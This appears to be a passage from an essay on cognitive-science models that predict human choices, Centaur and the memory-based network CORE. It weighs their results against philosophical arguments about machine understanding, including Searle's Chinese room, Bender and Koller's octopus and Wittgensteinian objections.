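Binz and colleagues tried to explain people's choices in an experiment where they picked between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that combines error with a penalty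 for each parameter, where lower is better.

Binz and colleagues then examined the ten choices where Centaur's predictions beat the rule's by the most. In each, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings, which a more reliable expert had recommended. People evidently gave the better expert more weight even when the ratings weren't tied. When they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the score improved to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

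The short rule is the explanation here. Centaur helped by showing which of the first rule's mistakes were avoidable, and once the researchers had the better rule, they no longer needed Centaur to predict this experiment. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models in this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. They say the models explain nothing about how people make choices.

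### A memory that stores its mistakes

Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's developers, have since tried the opposite approach, starting from established principles and seeing how much they predict. Their paper *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) introduced CORE, a network with 452,608 parameters. CORE reads the text of an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds and passes it through six layers of memory.

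Each layer stores associations between *keys* and *values*, both of which are lists of numbers. A key works like a label on a drawer, except that similar labels open partly the same drawers. At each step, the layer

1. lets everything in the memory fade a little,
2. looks up what the memory holds under the current key,
3. subtracts this from the current input to get the *prediction error*, and
4. stores a fraction of the error under the key.

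With a single number in place of each list, the rule is

new = α × old + β × (input − α × old),

where α is the share that survives fading and β is the learning rate. Suppose the memory holds 0.5 for slot machine B, which now pays 1. With α = 0.9, the 0.5 fades to 0.45, so the prediction error is 0.55. With β = 0.4, the memory adds 0.22 and now holds 0.67. If the machine had paid 0.45, there would have been nothing to add. Psychologists have used rules of this kind since the 1970s to describe how animals learn. In CORE, the network computes α, β and the keys afresh from each input, so what it learns and forgets depends on the context.

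To use its memory, a layer computes a *query* and adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys resemble the query. The last layer's output becomes a probability for each button.

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 7.0 million choices from 137 experiments. The data came from Psych-201, the successor to Centaur's dataset. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201 with records from 208,021 people. On sessions not used to train CORE, its error works out to 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies behind the experiments.

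The comparison favors CORE, which had trained on other people in all 62 studies and so only had to predict new people in familiar experiments. Centaur had trained on the older dataset, and Binz and Schulz don't report retraining it on the new one. Binz and colleagues had used at least four of the studies, including the three-option gambling task and the logical reasoning task, to test Centaur on unfamiliar experiments. AI systems had also rewritten the text of the experiments, so even the familiar ones may have differed from Centaur's training data.

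A better comparison is with a small transformer that Binz and Schulz trained on the same data. Its error was 0.55, and CORE beat it in every study. CORE takes speech sounds as input instead of the usual word fragments, but this explains little of its advantage, since a version that used word fragments still had an error of 0.45.

Binz and Schulz also removed CORE's other principles one at a time. With one layer of memory instead of six, the error rose to 0.60. It was 0.46 without forgetting, and about 0.45 when the memory stored the inputs themselves instead of prediction errors. Storing prediction errors, the principle with the longest history in theories of learning, therefore made the smallest difference. Having several layers, as nearly all modern networks do, made the largest.

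Besides aiming for low error, Binz and Schulz had CORE take part in the experiments itself. They checked its choices for 67 effects that the original studies had reported in people, and found 50.

| Area | Reproduced | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 | None |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 | Doing better after seeing what the other option would have paid |
| Risky and delayed rewards | 9 of 13 | Preferring the option that wins more often (two effects); preferring a right-skewed option, where large gains are rare; taking fewer risks in a loss-averse context |
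| Planning | 4 of 6 | Signs of planning in one two-step experiment; more planning after more intuitive instructions |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 | Benefits of practising one rule at a time (three effects); improving with practice in one task; failing to improve in a version with four unknown cues |
| Language and social judgement | 7 of 12 | Making sense of familiar and new compound words (two effects); spotting ungrammatical sentences; the effect of wording on moral dilemmas; the effect of an inferior third option on shoppers |

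This is much closer to the severe testing that Bowers and colleagues demand. Six of the misses were in the right direction but not statistically significant, and some of those effects are fragile in people too. But the 50 successes come from experiments in CORE's training data, so they don't show that it would reproduce an effect in an experiment outside that data.

### Why a small memory does so well

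CORE's success undermines the argument that Centaur must have a rich model of people because nothing simpler could predict them so well. CORE retrieves stored values by their similarity to the current case, which is the kind of process critics have in mind when they call a network a pattern matcher. Its six layers and changing keys let it do much more than find the nearest past case, but its only computations are writing to memory and reading from it, and it has no built-in variable for belief or desire.

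The experiments may not require such a variable. CORE's input text contains only the information the participant had. A predictor with no more information than the participant rarely has to distinguish what is true from what the participant thinks is true. Nothing in such a record resembles case 4, where the lunch is moved while Ana is away. Experiments about predicting other players are a partial exception, but most of the data concern gambling, learning and memory. Even with millions of these choices, a habit, a behaviour rule and an agent model could be almost as hard to tell apart as they are after 100 ordinary days in Ana's kitchen.

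The effects CORE misses suggest where a memory of the session is not enough. CORE has no mechanism for planning, and it has learned about language, prices and morality only from the experiments. A large language model already has such knowledge. This fits Oh and Gobet's finding that model size hardly matters in familiar experiments but helps in new ones. CORE's small size is therefore no reason to expect it to replace larger models in unfamiliar situations.

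CORE is also less transparent than its list of principles suggests. Binz and Schulz say that its principles are interpretable, but not its computations. We know a layer stores prediction errors under keys, but training determined how it computes the keys, and no theory explains their form.

Some of CORE's internal quantities behave as psychologists would expect. Theories of learning predict that people adjust less to each new result as evidence accumulates. In the part of CORE that showed this most clearly, the learning rate fell during a game in 15 of 17 experiments. Another theory holds that people start afresh when one event ends and another begins, and parts of CORE's memory faded much faster between games. Binz and Schulz picked out the clearest examples, but most of the layer showed the same tendencies. A learning rate in CORE is part of the formula, so it is certain to affect the output,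 unlike a variable that a probe finds. But Binz and Schulz didn't compare these rates with those of the people CORE was predicting, so the resemblance is to theories of learning in general.

Nobody has yet reported the most informative comparison of Centaur and CORE, which would be to train both on the same experiments and test them on experiments that neither had seen. Some of the new experiments should give the predictor information that the participant lacks, such as that the experimenter has secretly swapped two slot machines. A predictor that relied on the true payouts, rather than on what the participant had seen, would then predict that people switch machines earlier than they actually do.

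## Whether having a model amounts to understanding

Suppose researchers find an agent model of Ana inside a predictor, and editing that model changes the predictions in the right way. Several well-known arguments imply that the predictor still doesn't understand her, and most of them would apply however good the model was.

### The Chinese room

The most famous of these arguments began as a criticism of a small program that predicted human action. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about stories, using a "script" of what usually happens in a restaurant. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but a program of this kind could answer that he didn't.

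Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that the program understood such stories. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument has three premises:

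1. A program consists of operations on symbols that depend only on the symbols' shapes.
2. A person could carry out those operations for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

The rulebook can be as sophisticated as we like. It could include instructions to keep one card for where Ana thinks her lunch is and another for what she wants, and to change the first card only when the story describes her learning something. Searle would then be running an agent model by hand, without knowing that the cards were about a woman and her lunch. His argument, if it works, therefore counts against the belief model as much as against the habit predictor, whereas Block's conversation machine is a case against lookup.

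Searle's Chinese room argument is compatible with machines being able to think. He regarded the brain as a machine, and accepted that a device made of other materials might also understand. He denied only that a device could understand just by running the right program.

According to the *systems reply*, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did everything in his head, he would contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Searle also found it implausible that a person who knows no Chinese could, together with "bits of paper", form a system that understands it. A letter to The New York Review of Books objected that this remark showed he had misunderstood the reply.

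In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1980) used Jekyll and Hyde to distinguish the man who has memorised the rules from the process he carries out. The man is Mr Hyde, who everyone agrees knows no Chinese. The process is Dr Jekyll, who may understand Chinese if he meets the other conditions for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar case from the philosopher David Cole, who might still understand English even if each of his neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese.

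These cases show that we can't infer the system's ignorance from the man's. But they give no reason to think that the system understands, and Searle was right to complain that the systems reply simply assumes it. He also pointed out that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. Anyone who thinks the system understands has to explain what connects its symbols to hamburgers.

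### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn this connection from text alone. They define meaning as a relation,

M ⊆ E × I,

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Each pair links an expression e to a communicative intent i, something a speaker can use the expression to convey. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. Their argument is:

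1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A network that learns only by predicting text sees only the expressions.
3. The expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the link.

Therefore, such a network can't learn meaning, no matter how much text it sees.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It manages small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it passes as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

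This has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots routinely give sensible advice about such emergencies. Their success doesn't refute the argument, though, because many of them were trained on more than text, including images and people's ratings of their answers.

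Bender and Koller accept that some written data go beyond form, such as datasets that label how one text relates to another and code that comes with sample inputs and outputs. By the same standard, their argument may not apply to Centaur, whose training text links situations to what people did in them.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A *stochastic parrot* is a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They also assert that a language model produces text without any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They reason that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine can't do this.

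That reason is weak, because researchers found a representation of the board in the Othello network's activations even though its training data never included one. Determining whether a language model has a model of its reader likewise requires examining its activations. Editing a chatbot's apparent estimate of its user's intent has changed how often it refuses requests. The claim that language models lack communicative intent is harder to assess, because it is unclear what in a network would count as wanting to convey something.

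### Reference through other people

According to one influential theory, we can refer to Napoleon, whom nobody alive has met, because our use of his name goes back through a chain of speakers to people who knew him. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes how some philosophers extend this theory to language models. On their view, a model's word "strawberry" can refer to strawberries because the people who wrote its training text had eaten them, or had learned the word from people who had. Critics reply that reference requires bodily contact with the world, or an intention to communicate.

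History could also explain why a predictor's variables are about one person and not another. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. The system has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If we are inclined to say the system understands only the first Alex, we must be counting its history as well as its internal state. In the same way, a variable learned from Ana's records is about Ana, even if a stranger in another city has had an identical working life.

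This is a good reply to the claim that a network's symbols can't be about anything, but reference requires very little understanding. Someone who has heard the word "bassoon" once can ask what a bassoon is, and the question is about bassoons even though they know almost nothing about them. On this view, even the octopus might refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one.

### A representation without a practice

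Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that looking inside the network for meaning is a mistake from the start. The argument draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, and on Robert Brandom, who describes language as a practice of giving and asking for reasons. It can be set out as follows:

1. Expressions have meaning only within a practice whose members correct each other and answer for what they say.
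2. A language model doesn't take part in such a practice, because it makes no commitments and people do all the correcting.
3. Giving it a richer internal model doesn't change this.

A world model is therefore "a representation without a practice", and improving it brings the system no closer to meaning.

The case for the first premise comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. A machine's answers so far may fit the rule of addition, but they also fit infinitely many other rules that differ from addition in later cases. Nothing about the machine in isolation determines which continuation is correct. Fenoglio concludes that correctness depends on a community's shared practice.

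*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes another possible source of correctness. On some theories, a state has the function of representing something if a selection process, such as training, preserved it for doing so. If training preserved a variable because it tracked where people think their food is, the variable would be in error if it read "green" while Ana believed "blue", even if nobody noticed.

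Fenoglio could reply that the standard is still a human one because engineers choose what a network trains for. But nobody chose the standards by which natural selection shaped the brain. If selection can give brain states a function without anyone's agreement, an engineer's involvement does not seem to prevent training from doing the same.

Fenoglio's criterion concerns a system's standing among people, not its abilities, so no test of the predictor could settle whether it meets the criterion. A network could predict Ana's actions perfectly after every possible change in the kitchen and still not meet it. Fenoglio accepts this, but leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that standing.

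### Tracking states without grasping reasons

Another objection is that a model can follow everything that happens and still miss why it happens. *Beyond World Models* takes its clearest example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. The computer tests whether a number is prime, and if it finds a divisor, a particular line of dominoes falls. When someone enters 641, that line never falls, because 641 is prime.

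A model that tracks every domino can show that a domino in the line stayed up because its neighbours did. But the best explanation is that 641 is prime, and no list of standing and fallen dominoes contains that fact. The paper gives two other examples of this gap. A student can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

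*Beyond World Models* considers the reply that the model should include "641 is prime" as another state, and answers that if a state can stand for anything, no failure could count against the theory that understanding consists in having a world model. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it is less of a problem for claims about a particular network, because researchers can test whether the network has and uses a variable for primality, and may find that it doesn't. The paper doesn't claim that AI systems can't understand.

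An agent model comes closer to giving reasons than a record of dominoes does. Ana herself might explain opening the blue fridge by saying, "I thought my lunch was there." But an agent model can still miss the reason behind a desire. Suppose Ana stops using the blue fridge because she has quarrelled with a colleague who keeps his food in it. A model with a variable for "wants to avoid the blue fridge" will predict her behaviour well until the two make up. Someone who knows about the quarrel can make sense of her behaviour and has an idea of what would change it.

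### Understanding by degrees

Many philosophers think that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, which people can do more or less well. Chen and colleagues distinguish *model-based* accounts, on which understanding depends on what a system has inside it, from *ability-based* accounts, on which it depends on what the system can do.

One comparison uses two invented systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. The first looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The second calculates ½gt² and gets 76%, because it ignores air resistance. If understanding just means a high score on this test, the table understands falling better. On a model-based account, the formula understands it better because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favour the formula if it counts performance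 on new cases, since the table has no answer for a time that isn't in it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* divides understanding into three levels. *Conceptual* understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. *State-of-the-world* understanding means connecting things into facts and keeping track of changes. *Principled* understanding means finding a rule that unifies many facts.

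The paper's example of the conceptual level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

A model that predicts Ana's actions might have a single code for all the ways she can fail to see her lunch being moved, a current record of where she thinks it is, and the principle that people act on their beliefs. The paper stresses that such mechanisms exist alongside shallow rules and memorised fragments. The same network might therefore apply a principle in one case and a crude cue in the next, so a single grade for understanding people would be misleading.

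Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understood English well, French less well, German less still, and Chinese not at all. He thought a computer's understanding, like his understanding of Chinese, was zero. A graded account of understanding can't refute this on its own, because a scale can include zero. But Searle's reason for putting every computer program at zero was the Chinese room argument, so his claim is only as strong as that argument.

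On some accounts, understanding people also requires experience. Perhaps nobody can fully understand a grieving friend without having felt grief. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may instead be how people acquire the right model, in which case understanding would consist of having the model rather than the feeling. *The Chinese Room Argument* likewise notes that people who don't link understanding to consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

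### How people predict people

The *parity argument* is that pattern matching can't disqualify a machine from understanding people. People often rely on habit, stereotypes and past cases to predict one another, and we still say that they understand each other.

Searle considered a similar-sounding reply, that behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand, so we should judge computers by the same standard. He answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. That answer doesn't apply to the parity argument, because the parity argument compares the methods people and machines use.

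Psychologists and philosophers have two main theories of how people work out what others will do. According to *theory-theory*, we use an informal theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, much as inverse planning does. According to *simulation theory*, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and predict what we would do. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Whether they agreed or refused, the students tended to think that most others would do the same. Simulation would explain this, although the students may also have treated their own choice as evidence about what people are like.

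Many predictions don't seem to require either method. We expect a restaurant customer to pay because customers normally do, which is the kind of information Schank's script contained. We also predict from character, sometimes too readily. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. They tended to think the essays reflected the writers' real opinions even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side.

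A person's situation can affect what they do more than their character does. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson arranged for trainee ministers to pass a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Someone who knew how hurried each trainee was, but nothing about their beliefs, could have predicted fairly well whether they would help.

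There is therefore good evidence that people use shortcuts, though it doesn't establish what share of everyday predictions depends on them. The parity argument is weaker in its step from shortcuts to understanding. If a neighbour predicts that Ana will leave home at eight because she always does, we would say that he knows her routine, not that he understands her. We may credit people with understanding because of what they can do when the routine fails. The argument shows that a system can use pattern matching and still understand people, but not that a system that only matches patterns understands them.

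When a prediction fails, people can ask for reasons. If Ana unexpectedly opens the green fridge, a colleague can ask why and learn that she had read a note. Unlike Centaur, a chatbot can also ask her, and researchers could test whether it uses her answer by checking whether the answer changes its predictions of her other actions.

However, people's stated reasons can be wrong. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. A predictor that relied on their explanations would have missed the effect of position.

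Asking questions wouldn't satisfy Fenoglio either. A colleague who claims to know why Ana opened the green fridge has to defend or withdraw the claim if she objects. A chatbot can produce a defence or an apology, but Fenoglio holds that only people are answerable for what they say.

### Facts and words

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One points to its internal representations, another to its test results, another to its history, and another to whether it has experiences. They could accept all of each other's evidence and still disagree, because they mean different things by "understand". The disputes about predictors can be sorted in a similar way:

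| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the predictor have variables for what Ana believes and wants, and does it use them? | Probes and activation edits |
| Does it predict her correctly after an unfamiliar change? | Experiments under new conditions |
| How much can a network learn about the world from text alone? | Training one only on text and testing it |
| How often do people predict each other from habits or traits? | Psychology experiments |
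| Does the predictor have experiences? | There is no agreed test |
| If it has an accurate model but no experiences or social standing, does it understand her? | Largely a choice about how to use "understand" |

Searle would have rejected the last answer. He thought that there are clear cases in which the word "understanding" literally applies, and that we can know as a fact that thermostats have no beliefs. McCarthy thought that we may ascribe beliefs to a system when this is the best way to express what we know about it, a view close to Dennett's intentional stance. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. Whether the thermostat really has beliefs, beyond the usefulness of describing it that way, is a philosophical question that neither an experiment nor a definition will settle.

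Disagreements about the word "understanding" can still have practical consequences. Whether people accept an AI therapist for anxious patients may depend on whether they think it understands them. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing an account of understanding that suits the purpose. Accurate predictions may be enough for a shop planning its coupons, but a patient might reasonably prefer a therapist who knows what anxiety feels like, even if a machine could predict her next panic attack more accurately.
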